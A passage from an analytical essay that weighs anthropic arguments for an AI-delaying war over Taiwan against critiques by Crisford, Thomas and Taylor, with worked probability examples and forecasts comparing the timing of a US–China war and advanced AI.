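Karlin thinks a conventional war would no longer cause much delay once AI was doing a large part of AI research, so his deadline for such a war is earlier than the arrival of deadly AI. He also cites Aschenbrenner's remark that forecasts of AGI and of a Chinese invasion show an "eerie convergence" around 2027. The anthropic argument would lead us to expect this convergence, but it's weak support because the growth of China's navy also explains the invasion date.

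### Pereira's argument against superintelligence

In *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, Pereira (2017) reaches a related conclusion without assuming that AI is dangerous. He starts from the idea that we should expect to be typical observers. Other animals vastly outnumber humans, and many are probably conscious, so a random observer would almost certainly not be human. Pereira therefore weights each observer-moment by how much consciousness it contains. A human moment then counts for much more than a mouse's, so being human may be typical.

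The same rule, applied to the future, counts against the arrival of superintelligence. By this Pereira means an AI that exceeds the cleverest human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. If people built one, he argues, many more would probably follow, and their minds would make up most of the consciousness that ever exists. Human experience would then be very untypical. Since we should expect our experience to be typical, we should doubt that people will build superintelligence.

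Suppose that superintelligent minds will either have 99.9 per cent of all conscious experience, with humans having the rest, or never exist. If you thought the two outcomes equally likely beforehand, the fact that you are human would reduce the probability of the first to about 0.1 per cent. The result is extreme because the example assumes that the AI would be conscious. An AI that wasn't conscious could take over the world and humans would still be typical observers. Pereira discusses this possibility and claims only that his argument makes superintelligence less likely.

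He doesn't say what would prevent it. People might destroy themselves first, or the technology might be much harder to develop than they think. A war that delayed AI by five years would make no difference to his argument, because the superintelligent minds would still outnumber us in the end. He is also reasoning about all intelligent life in the universe, so superintelligence could be rare overall and still arise on Earth.

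Pereira's argument is therefore hard to combine with Karlin's. Karlin expects surviving histories to lead to countless conscious minds, and if most of those were far more intelligent than we are, Pereira would count that as evidence against such a future. Karlin could reply that many of them would be simulations of people like us, but Pereira doubts that there would be enough simulated people. A computer can't simulate a world as complex as its own in real time, and each simulation inside another would have less computing power left for conscious minds.

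## The case against the anthropic argument

Critics have written much more about the original anthropic shadow, the undercounting of past disasters, than about the forecast that Kruel and Karlin built on it. The critics' arguments don't directly refute the forecast, because predictions of a war over Taiwan don't rely on counts of past eruptions. But we can use the critics' method to check the forecast, by stating an exact rule for anthropic reasoning and doing the arithmetic.

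### Survival is evidence too

In June 2022 Toby Crisford, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, described a planet where a recurring disaster never kills anyone but sometimes turns the sky permanently from blue to green. After a million years the sky is still blue. The inhabitants can estimate the risk by counting past disasters and ignoring the sky, because two effects cancel exactly. For any given level of risk, planets with blue skies have had fewer disasters than average, which on its own would make the inhabitants' history understate the risk. But the sky is also more likely to stay blue where disasters are rare, so a blue sky is itself evidence of lower risk.

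Crisford found no good reason to treat our existence differently from any other observation, such as the colour of the sky. One possible reason is that existing is never surprising, since nobody could observe the alternative. He tests this with Russian roulette. A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival were no evidence about which gun was picked, the player would have no reason to prefer either gun for the next round. But keeping the same gun gives about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 0.1 per cent for swapping.

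*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) applies the same reasoning to the supervolcano model of Ćirković and colleagues, in which scientists underestimate the risk by a factor of 5.5. In earlier work, Ćirković had called this factor the overconfidence parameter and thought that a large value would make the past nearly useless as a guide. Thomas accepts the arithmetic. If you already knew that an eruption had a 50 per cent chance in each period, and that people survive one eruption in ten, you would expect survivors to find traces in about one period in 11. But Thomas argues that it doesn't follow that someone who finds traces in one period in 11 should put the chance at 50 per cent.

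A small calculation shows why. Suppose the Earth has been through 11 periods and people survived the single eruption that took place. If the chance of an eruption in each period is p, the probability of this record is

P(record) = 11 × p × 0.1 × (1 − p)¹⁰

The chance that a planet lasts 11 periods with exactly one eruption is about 0.05 per cent if p, the chance of an eruption in each period, is 1/2, and 3.9 per cent if p is 1/11. The record therefore favours the lower value by about 72 to 1. The 0.1 chance of surviving an eruption cancels when you compare the two values of p, so this ratio doesn't depend on how deadly the eruptions are. Ćirković and colleagues describe a real effect, since among planets that last 11 periods, a record with exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as common when p is 1/2. But a planet is 281 times as likely to last that long when p is 1/11, and 281 divided by 3.9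 is 72. Thomas thinks believers in the anthropic shadow have counted the 3.9 and left out the 281.

Survivors are sometimes a biased sample, as the bomber example suggests. In Thomas's example, a man looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. He learns nothing about the diet from their long lives, because he would have found ten centenarians whatever they ate. If he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, he would have learned a lot. Thomas thinks it is wrong to assume that humanity's long history is as uninformative as the centenarians' long lives.

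The remaining worry is that nobody on Earth could have observed their own extinction. Thomas imagines a Martian called Jill, who is safe from Earth's volcanoes and knows everything about them that Jack knows on Earth. Jill could have watched life on Earth end, so for her its survival is ordinary evidence that eruptions are rare. The only relevant thing Jack knows that Jill doesn't is that he is Jack, which is no evidence of how often volcanoes erupt. He should therefore make the same estimate as Jill.

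If Thomas is right, correcting for the anthropic shadow can make the world look more dangerous than it is. Tegmark and Bostrom designed a calculation from the age of the Earth to avoid the shadow. With 95 per cent confidence, they ruled out cosmic disasters more frequent than one every 2.5 billion years. Thomas gets 4.5 billion years by simply using the time that has passed without one.

### The Cold War under two rules

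People sometimes say that avoiding a nuclear war isn't evidence of how dangerous the Cold War was, since we wouldn't be here otherwise. Jessica Taylor tested this claim in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, using both the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA). In the model, human nature and politics make the risk of nuclear war either high or low, and a cold war either happens or doesn't, which gives four equally likely kinds of world. A cold war kills everyone 99 per cent of the time in a high-risk world and 10 per cent of the time in a low-risk one. A billion people live before the cold war, and another billion live after it unless it kills everyone.

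Suppose you are living after a cold war. Only 1 per cent of high-risk worlds that had a cold war survived it, compared with 90 per cent of low-risk worlds. Each world you could be in has two billion people in total, so population gives no reason to favour one over another. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) therefore both give odds of 90 to 1 that the risk was low. Before doing the calculation, Taylor had expected SSA to support the anthropic shadow.

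Turchin replied with an example in which two universes have 100 planets each, and a collider accident destroys 99 planets in one universe and none in the other. A random survivor is 100 times as likely to be in the safe universe, which fully offsets the anthropic shadow. He added, correctly, that this works only if the two kinds of universe are equally common. But dangerous universes would have to outnumber safe ones by more than 100 to 1 before a survivor should expect to be in a dangerous one. Someone who believed that would already have strong reasons to fear colliders, and the shadow would not add to them.

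Turchin also suggested a narrower reference class of people who think about anthropic reasoning. Most of them started in the 1990s or later, and a nuclear war would have hit university cities and left few such people. He thought this would restore the anthropic shadow. Crisford had already found that the shadow can return only if there are so many inhabited planets that even a dangerous universe is sure to contain survivors, and if your reference class includes only observers at the same point in their planet's history as you. You could then learn nothing about the risk from finding yourself alive at that point. Crisford thinks such a class is arbitrary, and it isn't clear what "the same point" would mean on a planet with a different history.

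With a wider reference class, extra planets make little difference. In a discussion of Thomas's paper, one reader considered two planets where the risk of extinction in each period is either 50 or 10 per cent, with equal prior probability. For someone who has survived one period, the chance that the risk is 50 per cent is 35.7 per cent under the self-indication assumption (SIA) and 38.5 per cent under the self-sampling assumption (SSA). The commenter trammell, a research affiliate of the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, replied that this small gap shouldn't count as an anthropic shadow. It comes from the Doomsday argument, which is part of SSA and favours worlds with fewer people.

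### What carries over to a forecast

Crisford and Thomas's main result doesn't apply to the argument about Taiwan. It concerns how survivors of a danger should interpret the record of it, while Karlin is trying to predict what will happen to people who may or may not survive. You could therefore reject the anthropic shadow completely and still believe in a future anthropic shadow, despite the shared name.

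Taylor's result is more useful here because it shows when the choice of rule matters. SSA and SIA disagree only if the worlds you might be in have different populations. We are in that situation before advanced AI, since some of the histories we might be in will end soon and others will continue for a very long time.

In Taylor's own model, the chance of a cold war for someone living before it is 50 per cent under SIA but about 61 per cent under SSA. The SSA figure is higher because a cold war often kills everyone, and SSA gives more weight to histories with fewer people. SSA therefore makes an event more likely if it tends to end history early, which is the opposite of what Karlin needs.

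Thomas's view of known chances also applies to the anthropic argument. He argues that if you know the chance of an event, your confidence that it will happen should normally match that chance, however many people will live as a result. If a fair coin landing heads will lead to a billion births, you should still put heads at 50 per cent. Thomas admits that philosophers will dispute this. Someone who had no idea who they were or when they lived might need to reason differently, but he doesn't want such a bizarre case to determine how we ordinarily reason about coins.

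On this view, an analyst whose ordinary evidence gives a 10 per cent chance of war should keep that estimate. We don't know the chance of war the way we know a coin's chance of landing heads, but that is a reason to treat the estimate as tentative, not to raise it.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance of a war that sets AI back. If the war happens, humanity has a 50 per cent chance of surviving advanced AI, perhaps because people use the delay to make it safe. Without the war, the chance of survival is only 10 per cent. The number of people alive today is the same either way. Out of 1,000 possible histories, we would then expect:

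| | War | No war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| AI kills everyone | 50 | 810 | 860 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A war occurs in 50 of the 140 histories in which people survive, or 36 per cent. A historian in the year 2200 who had lost all records of our century could reasonably use that figure, but we can't, because we don't yet know whether people will survive. All 1,000 histories contain people in our position, including the 860 in which AI kills everyone.

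Someone more worried about AI might put the chance of survival without a war at 1 per cent. Nine surviving histories would then have no war and 50 would have one, so a war would have occurred in 85 per cent of them. "If we survive, there was probably a setback" would be true, but the chance of a war would still be 10 per cent. Similarly, if a man with a failing heart is alive in ten years, he has probably had a transplant, but that doesn't make it likely that a donor will be found for him.

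SIA gives the same probability as the ordinary forecast, because every history contains equally many people living in the 2020s. The war still happens in 100 of the 1,000 histories, so its probability stays at 10 per cent. If nobody later reproduces our experiences, the billions of people who may live in the future don't affect this result, because they know that they aren't us.

SSA gives a lower figure. Under this rule, each history counts according to the share of its observers who are in your situation. Suppose that if people survive, the total number who ever live is m times as large as if AI kills everyone soon. Our share of the observers in a surviving history is then m times smaller, so we divide the weight of those histories by m:

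P(war) = (50 + 50/m) / (860 + 140/m)

The numerator counts the histories with a war, and the denominator counts all histories. If m is 10, the chance of war is 6.3 per cent. If the surviving future is vast, the terms with m become negligible, leaving 50 in 860, or about 6 per cent. This assumes that a history in which AI kills everyone has about the same number of people whether or not a war comes first, and that the reference class includes people in the distant future. If the class contained only people alive today, SSA would give 10 per cent too.

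The fall from 10 to 6 per cent comes from the Doomsday argument. Being early counts against a populous future, and a war makes a populous future more likely, so being early also counts against the war. This isn't a good reason to relax about Taiwan, because many philosophers reject the Doomsday argument. *Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen 2019) says that the standard version has a crucial flaw and examines a related argument that avoids it. The related argument assumes that we are very unlikely to be among the most important people who will ever live. If humanity had a vast future and our decisions about AI determined it, we would be among those people, so we should doubt that this future will come. Mogensen sees a way to resist this conclusion, but the argument is another case in which reasoning from our own typicality counts against the populous future that Karlin expects.

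The figure rises above 10 per cent only if we add people whose experience is just like ours. Suppose each surviving history includes ten simulations of our present and the simulated people are conscious. Each of the 140 surviving histories then contains 11 versions of the present, while each of the other 860 contains one. There are 50 × 11 + 50 = 600 versions with a war and 90 × 11 + 810 = 1,800 without one. If we are equally likely to be in any of these 2,400 versions, the chance of a war rises to 25 per cent. But 1,400 of the versions are simulations, so there is also a 58 per cent chance that we are simulated.

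This calculation works under SIA. SSA gives the same answer only if the universe is large enough that all these histories happen somewhere. Taylor notes that arguments from ancestor simulations need a similar assumption under SSA. If only one history is real and its future is vast, the simulated people are a tiny share of everyone who ever lives, and SSA again gives about 6 per cent.

### What the extra premises cost

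Increasing the number of simulations raises the chance of a war, but never above 36 per cent. With 100 simulations in each surviving world, the chance of a war is 34 per cent, and the chance that we are simulated is 93 per cent.

All of this increase comes from the possibility that we are simulated. With ten simulations per world, 500 of the 1,400 simulated versions have a war, which is 36 per cent. Among the 1,000 original versions, 100 have a war, which is still 10 per cent. The argument therefore does not raise the probability that missiles will hit physical factories in Taiwan in an unsimulated world.

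Taylor gives a practical reason to act on that answer. People who really live before advanced AI can affect what happens, and they have more use for money than people in a simulation of the past. So it makes sense to bet as if you were one of them. Taylor isn't sure how to fit this into a general theory, because it seems to make probabilities depend on how much influence you have. But the approach is hard to fault as a guide to buying shares or planning for a war.

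The figure of 25 per cent also assumes that later people simulate their own past and include the war. They might be more curious about how history could have gone differently. If a war happened in only 10 per cent of their simulations, 140 of the 1,400 simulated versions would have one. Adding the 100 original versions with a war gives 240 out of 2,400, which brings the chance back to 10 per cent. So for the argument to work, survivors must run simulations, the simulated people must be conscious, and the simulations must keep recreating the kind of history that saved the survivors.

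Quantum immortality would make the survivor's figure a forecast even without simulations. If you are certain to find yourself alive, you can ignore the 860 histories in which AI kills everyone and put the probability of war at 36 per cent. Miller and Turchin both think quantum immortality is quite likely. Even people who accept the underlying physics disagree about it. According to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, the physicist Max Tegmark thinks someone in such an experiment should always expect to survive. The physicist Sean Carroll and the philosophers David Papineau and David Wallace think the branches make no difference, and that you should expect what someone in a single world governed by chance would expect. On their view, the forecast stays at 10 per cent.

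Quantum immortality has consequences that are hard to accept in other cases. It implies that the man with the failing heart should be confident that a donor will be found, although his doctor, with the same medical evidence, should not. Jill on Mars would put the chance of a war over Taiwan at 10 per cent while Jack put it at 36 per cent, only because AI could kill him but not her. A government preparing for the war on everyone's behalf would have little use for Jack's figure.

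The theory is also about one person's survival, while the example uses humanity's chance of survival. A single person might live through an AI disaster in some branch by a strange accident that saved nobody else. We would need to know how often a war saves that person, and we can't work that out from the figures of 50 and 10 per cent. Even if we ignore this problem, 64 per cent of the surviving histories have no war.

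### How long the setback would have to last

Turchin accepts the general idea of a future anthropic shadow, but he objects that a five-year delay would add too few observers.

But the thousand years he asks for would create a new problem. At today's population, a moment picked at random from the years between 1975 and the end of the setback would have only about a 4 per cent chance of coming before the war. We live before the war, so our position in such a history would be very unusual. The extra centuries make a random observer more likely to belong to this history but less likely to live at our point in it, and these two effects cancel. Only the number of moments like ours matters, and that number is the same whether the setback lasts five years or a thousand.

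Taylor reports a similar point from Michael Vassar about nuclear war. A nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone, and the survivors would rebuild. If such wars were likely, we should therefore expect to be living after the first one and to find evidence of mass deaths from it, but we find no such evidence.

Later people could change the count by remembering or simulating our time, as Karlin expects. The number of times they did so would then matter more than the length of the setback, and a five-year delay might be enough if a rich civilisation followed it. But this doesn't strengthen the case for the thousand-year setback that Turchin describes. In that scenario, endless drone attacks destroy any large computing centre, so people are unlikely to run many simulations of their ancestors.

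Someone could still count all the later observers by treating us as a random pick from whole histories and giving more weight to histories with long futures. In the worked example, this would move the forecast towards 36 per cent as the future got longer. But it would be like using SIA without then taking into account today's date, which is one of the few things we know for certain about our position.

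### The charge that it is magic

A commenter under Karlin's essay, who posts as Ape in the coat, made a simpler objection. The commenter argued that no materialist would take seriously a claim that a psychic power of the soul, granted by God, protected civilisation from extinction, yet people who should know better start to agree when Karlin attributes the same protection to anthropic effects of consciousness. The commenter called this magic under a new name, and thought that a theory implying we live inside an unbroken prophecy is probably wrong, contrasting it with the boring alternative that people build AI and die.

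Turchin answered that we can already observe one such miracle. Life has survived on Earth for about four billion years despite changes in the Sun's brightness, asteroids and supervolcanoes. He cited a 1999 article by A. Shcherbakov, which argued that the atmosphere had stayed roughly between 10 and 40 °C. Four times the Earth nearly froze over, and another four times it nearly entered a runaway greenhouse that could have raised temperatures to hundreds of degrees. Each time, something such as a volcanic eruption prevented the disaster at the last minute. Turchin thinks observation selection explains this best. The commenter replied that observation selection explains this luck no better than divine intervention does, and that using a different word only makes people feel less confused.

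The commenter dismisses the anthropic explanation for the past too readily. If there are many planets and most freeze or boil, a few will escape by luck, and any observers will live on those. Their survival doesn't require a protective force, just as winning a lottery doesn't require outside help when millions of people bought tickets.

But this kind of luck gives no protection in the future. A planet that has escaped eight disasters can still fall to the ninth, just as a lottery winner has only the usual chance of winning next week. Turchin himself argues, in his essay about the pin and the balloon, that a long run of luck may leave a planet more fragile than it looks. His example supports observation selection as an explanation of history, but it doesn't show that a war that would stop AI development is coming. The charge of magic holds against the argument as a forecast unless someone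 adds simulations, quantum immortality or another premise that connects future survival to what we should expect now.

### The record since 2022

In an October 2022 version of the argument, Kruel suggested that people would find themselves in histories where computing power stays expensive enough to hold AI back. Chips are still scarce four years later, but mainly because AI companies are buying so many. No war has closed Taiwan's factories, and neither shortages nor export controls have stopped the leading companies from improving their systems.

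How much this counts against the argument depends on how large an effect its supporters expected. In the earlier example, with deadly AI five years away, the anthropic argument raised the yearly chance of a war that stops AI from 2 per cent to about 10 per cent. The chance of four years without such a war is 92 per cent on the ordinary estimate and 66 per cent on the anthropic one. Four years without one is therefore weak evidence, shifting the odds against the anthropic estimate by a factor of about 1.4. A supporter could also fairly say that the war only has to come before deadly AI does.

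People have built much more capable AI systems in recent years and are still alive, which is some evidence that such systems don't kill everyone by default. The evidence is weak, because few of those who fear superintelligence expected the models of 2023 or 2024 to be lethal. But a supporter of the anthropic argument can't dismiss it by saying that survivors were bound to find that AI hadn't killed them yet. In Crisford's roulette example, a player who survives a round was also bound to find himself alive, but he has still learned something about the gun.

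Karlin wrote that if the argument is right, we should see increasingly weird and unlikely events, a break in the long trend towards peace, and the rise of populist movements and movements that claim neighbouring territory. He also expected conspiracy theories to replace reasoned argument and people to become more afraid of war. Most of these trends were well under way when he published the list in May 2025, so they can't test his theory as a prediction could. They also have ordinary explanations, and "weird and unlikely events" is such a broad category that some will happen in any year.

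A war over Taiwan that stopped AI would support the anthropic argument, but less than its supporters might think. If the ordinary forecast of such a war is 10 per cent and the anthropic forecast is 25 per cent, the war would favour the anthropic forecast by 2.5 to 1. If the forecast period passed without one, that would favour the ordinary forecast by 1.2 to 1. Neither result would settle the matter, especially as people could still dispute whether the ordinary forecast had been too low.

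The forecast would be most plainly wrong if advanced AI arrived on time and killed everyone, but nobody would be left to record the mistake. Survivors could therefore think the argument's record is better than it is, a selection effect its supporters ought to recognise.

Karlin predicts that a catastrophe between 2025 and the early 2030s will set AI back by years or decades without causing human extinction. If advanced AI arrives in that period without such a catastrophe and people are still alive, his prediction will have failed. But he could still keep the anthropic reasoning and conclude that AI wasn't lethal.

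## How likely a great-power war is before AI is far advanced

Without the anthropic argument, the chance that a war stops AI depends on how likely the United States and China are to go to war before AI is too advanced for a war to hold it back. There is little good evidence about when either will happen, but people have made estimates for both, and from these we can do a simple calculation of the chance that war comes first.

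### Forecasts of war

Most of the numbers come from forecasting platforms, where anyone can enter a probability. On Metaculus, the combined forecast for *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, 2021) was 9 per cent in December 2024, with a range of 5 to 20. By November 2025, 575 people had answered the question and the combined forecast was 15 per cent. The implied risk per year rose by a slightly larger proportion, because the later forecast covered about a year less.

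Improve the News' *Metaculus* quotes a Metaculus forecast for an attack on Taiwan in 2026. Polymarket, where people bet money on events, has a market on an invasion by the end of the year. In June, Struct, a website that tracks Polymarket's prices, showed "No" at 93 per cent.

| Event | Period | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China war | Before 2035 | 9% | December 2024 |
| US–China war | Before 2035 | 15% | November 2025 |
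| US–China war | Before 2050 | 15% | November 2025 |
| Active warfare between the US and China | Before 2027 | 2.5% | November 2025 |
| Nuclear conflict between any of the US, China and Taiwan | Before 2030 | 1% | November 2025 |
| Nuclear conflict between any of the US, China and Taiwan | Before 2035 | 1.5% | November 2025 |
| China attacks or blockades Taiwan | During 2026 | 10% | 2026 |
| China invades Taiwan | By the end of 2026 | 7% | June 2026 |

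In late 2025, Metaculus users gave a 15 per cent chance of war before 2035, or about 1.8 per cent a year, and a 2.5 per cent chance before 2027, or about 2.2 per cent a year. So 2 per cent a year is a fair summary of their view. Their longer forecasts are much less reliable. They also gave a 15 per cent chance of war before 2050, which would imply no risk between 2035 and 2050, probably because only 60 people answered that question. Only 28 answered the one about nuclear conflict.

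Karlin thought in May 2025 that the chance of a US–China war by 2050 was probably above 10 per cent but below 50, or between 0.4 and 2.7 per cent a year. This range includes the Metaculus figure but is too wide to be strong evidence for it. He started from the work of the political scientist Graham Allison, who found that most cases of a rising power challenging the dominant one ended in war, and who has put the risk for the United States and China at 25 to 50 per cent. Karlin also mentions China's rapid military build-up and its barges that would be useful for little except a landing. On the other side, he notes that Xi Jinping tends to be cautious abroad and can't be certain his forces would win quickly.

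Karlin is worried partly because Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite heavy casualties, which many people had assumed ageing, fairly rich societies would no longer tolerate. Russia kept its army supplied with men by paying poor, middle-aged volunteers enormous bonuses, and Karlin thinks other powers have noticed. A commenter replied that this method depends on Russia's mixture of poverty, fear and apathy. Recruitment also matters less for Taiwan than for Ukraine, because the hard part of an invasion would be getting an army across the sea.

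Other experts are less worried. Jia's *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong* reports that Yan, a well-known Chinese scholar of international relations, considers the risk of war low. American intelligence agencies do not think China has firmly committed to invading Taiwan in 2027.

### An invasion need not become a great-power war

China could invade Taiwan without fighting the United States. In October 2024, Metaculus' *If China invades Taiwan before 2035, will the US respond* (2022) gave a 65 per cent chance that the United States would respond with military force. A month later, forecasters answering Barnett's *If China launches an invasion of Taiwan before 2035* gave a 71 per cent chance that China would then attack the United States. Multiplying the two suggests that a little under half of invasions would lead to a Chinese attack on the United States.

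The first figure also gives a rough check on the war forecast. If every US–China war began with an invasion of Taiwan and an American response, a 15 per cent chance of war would imply about a 23 per cent chance of invasion. For the supply of chips, the chance of invasion matters more than the chance of war, because an invasion could stop Taiwan's factories even if the Americans stayed out. A blockade could stop them too. Using the 2 per cent figure as the yearly risk to AI therefore probably understates the danger.

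Prices on Polymarket look too high, though. Karlin quoted 12 per cent for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2025. At another point that year, Mike Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted 6 per cent in a CFR newsletter. No invasion came, and Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan in 2025?* shows the market as resolved with "Yes" at zero. This alone is weak evidence that the prices were too high, since even a 12 per cent chance of invasion implies an 88 per cent chance of none.

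The comparison with Metaculus is better evidence. If an invasion by the end of 2026 had a 7 per cent chance in June, and the United States had a 65 per cent chance of responding to one, the risk of a US–China clash in those six months was about 4.5 per cent. Metaculus users had put this risk at 2.5 per cent for a period twice as long.

Part of the gap may come from the wording. According to Struct, "Yes" in the 2025 market required an offensive meant to establish control over any part of Taiwan's territory, including any inhabited island. China could have met that condition by seizing Kinmen, which lies a few kilometres from its coast and makes no advanced chips. Orrery's market *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* is probably a weaker guide, because people had traded only $2.3 million on it by late July 2026, compared with $15 million on the 2025 question and $73.3 million on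 the one for the end of 2026.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry for an essay competition, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders put war into a forecast of AI itself. By transformative AGI they mean roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They list ten things that must all go right by 2043, and give each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

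| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots become available in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
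| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4 per cent. The paper puts the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40 per cent, and the chance that such a war would delay AGI past the deadline at about 75 per cent. Together these give a 30 per cent chance of derailment by war, and so a 70 per cent chance of avoiding it. The 30 per cent works out at roughly 1.9 per cent a year, which is close to the Metaculus rate. The paper recommends a lower figure for readers who expect AGI within five to ten years, since there would be less time for a war. At the same yearly rate, the chance of derailment would be about 9 per cent over five years or 17 per cent over ten.

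War has very little effect on the paper's conclusion. Removing the risk of war would raise its estimate from 0.4 to 0.6 per cent. The probabilities of the first five steps alone multiply to about 1 per cent, so the conclusion depends mainly on whether the technology can be ready and cheap in time.

Those steps look more achievable than they did in 2023. Heavy investment in AI has greatly increased the supply of chips and power. Companies pay billions for AI that writes software, so it is evidently cheap enough for some skilled work, although it is not yet the all-purpose worker whose cost the paper estimated. Robots have probably made the least progress. None of the five possible derailments has stopped AI so far, but this is weak evidence against the paper's estimates. Even if the 30 per cent estimate for war is right, the chance of getting through the first three and a half years without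 it was about 94 per cent.

The definition is a bigger problem for using the paper here. It is so demanding that the paper allows that expensive superhuman AI could exist by 2043 without meeting it. But AI could take over most AI research without any robots, and Karlin thinks a conventional war would cause much less delay after that. So a reader could accept the 0.4 per cent and still think the period in which a war could matter is short.

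### When AI might be far advanced

Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, is near the early end of the range. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They define this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Their dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier.

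Much of the change came from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human would need. Kokotajlo now thinks this length is doubling every four months, whereas he previously estimated five and a half. He adds that some researchers at AI companies expect automated research even sooner, while many other researchers expect it later.

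AI Futures' forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out the possibility of war. A reader who wants to predict when advanced AI will actually arrive has to allow for one. But the forecasts suit an estimate of whether war or advanced AI will come first, because that estimate depends on how fast AI would progress without a war.

### The race between the two dates

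If the risk of war is 2 per cent a year from the start of 2027, the chance of a war is about 6 per cent by the end of 2029 and about 15 per cent by the end of 2034. If an automated coder were due in the middle of 2028, the chance of a war before it arrived would be about 3 per cent. If it were due on Lifland's date, the chance would be about 7 per cent.

But nobody knows the date of AI either. The simplest way to include that uncertainty is to give AI a constant yearly rate of arrival as well. If war arrives at rate w and advanced AI at rate a, and the two are independent, then

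P(war comes first) = w / (w + a)

With w at 2 per cent and a at 15 per cent, war comes first in 2 cases out of 17, or about 12 per cent. An AI rate of 15 per cent means even odds of advanced AI by about mid-2031. At 30 per cent the date is spring 2029, and at 5 per cent it is about 2040.

| Yearly risk of war | AI at 30% a year | AI at 15% a year | AI at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 3% | 9% |
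| 1% | 3% | 6% | 17% |
| 2% | 6% | 12% | 29% |
| 4% | 12% | 21% | 44% |

The chance that war comes before advanced AI is below 50% throughout this table. It would be above 50% only if the yearly risk of war were higher than the yearly chance of advanced AI, and to expect that, someone would have to be very pessimistic about Taiwan or very sceptical about AI.

The 12 per cent covers any US–China war, including one that does AI little harm. If three in four such wars would set AI back, the chance of one that does so before AI is far advanced is about 9 per cent. That figure includes delays of any length.

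A constant rate is also unrealistic for AI, because some of the necessary work has to come before the rest. If advanced AI can't arrive for five years and then has the same 15 per cent rate, the chance that war comes first rises from 12 to 20 per cent.

Someone unsure whether AI will advance quickly or slowly should work out the chance that war comes first in each case and average those chances, rather than average the AI rates. If the AI rate is equally likely to be 30 per cent or 5 per cent, the chance that war comes first is 6 per cent in the fast case and 29 per cent in the slow one, which averages to about 17 per cent. Using the average AI rate of 17.5 per cent would give only 10 per cent. The slow case raises the average because it leaves many more years for a war. People with short timelines who admit they might be wrong therefore have reason to take war somewhat more seriously than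 their best-guess date suggests.

### Whether fast AI progress makes war likelier

This assumes the two dates are independent, and they may not be. Karlin's range of 10 to 50 per cent is for historically normal rivalry, and he says a race for AI would raise the risk massively.

The best argument for expecting a great-power war before AI is far advanced starts from the political scientist James Fearon's account of why states go to war. War is wasteful, so both sides would usually prefer some bargain to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach one is that a country about to become much stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

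Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100. If they fought today, the weaker one could expect to win 50 on average, at a cost of 20, so fighting is worth 30 to it. If the balance of power will slip slowly, and it can still get 45 by negotiating next year, it should wait. But if its rival is about to build AI that would let it dictate terms, and the weaker country expects to be left with 10, then 30 from a war today looks better. A preventive war pays when

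power about to be lost > cost of fighting

Here the loss is 40 and the cost is 20. Fast progress increases the danger because power shifts a lot before countries have much time to negotiate guarantees. Countries can also hide what their AI can do, so a government may fight because it overestimates its own strength or its rival's lead. Karlin compares the situation to the computer game *Civilization*, in which losing players often start a nuclear war just before a rival wins the space race.

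Nuclear weapons weaken the argument. If the losses from fighting in the same inequality are 500 instead of 20, no plausible decline in influence justifies war, so a government would have to believe that AI threatened its survival. Invading Taiwan would also be a poor way to stop an American AI project that was nearly finished, because American data centres would keep running on the chips they already had. An invasion would be more effective years earlier, when few leaders are likely to be sure that AI will be decisive. Sabotage, as in mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), would bring smaller losses at either stage.

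AI could make peace easier if it creates enormous wealth, because countries would have more to share and more to lose by fighting. According to Jia, Yan expects the two countries to compete hard over technology while agreeing on rules to keep the competition from ending in catastrophe. But such rules take years to negotiate, and the dangerous period might be over in months.

The record so far fits either view. The Metaculus forecast of war rose from 9 to 15 per cent between December 2024 and November 2025, while AI advanced quickly. But the United States also imposed extreme tariffs in 2025, which could explain the rise just as well. Forecasters on Metaculus had surely heard of the AI race, so anyone who adds something for AI to their 15 per cent may be counting it twice. Karlin's range doesn't have this problem, because he left the race out.

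Even if AI progress raises the risk of war, war won't necessarily become more likely to come first, because that depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If AI progress doubled in speed, so that its rate rose from 15 to 30 per cent, and the risk of war doubled to 4 per cent as a result, war would still come first 12 per cent of the time. For that share to rise, the risk of war has to grow proportionally faster than the chance of AI becoming far advanced. That could happen if governments became alarmed well before AI reached that point. If the risk of war rose to 6 per cent while AI's rate stayed at 15 per cent, war would have a 29 per cent chance of coming first.

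Uncertainty about whether AI makes war more or less likely is a reason to raise the estimate slightly. If AI is equally likely to triple the risk of war or to cut it to a third, the chance that war comes before AI is far advanced is either 29 or 4 per cent. The average is about 16 per cent, compared with 12 if AI makes no difference.

### The Taiwan Strait in late 2026

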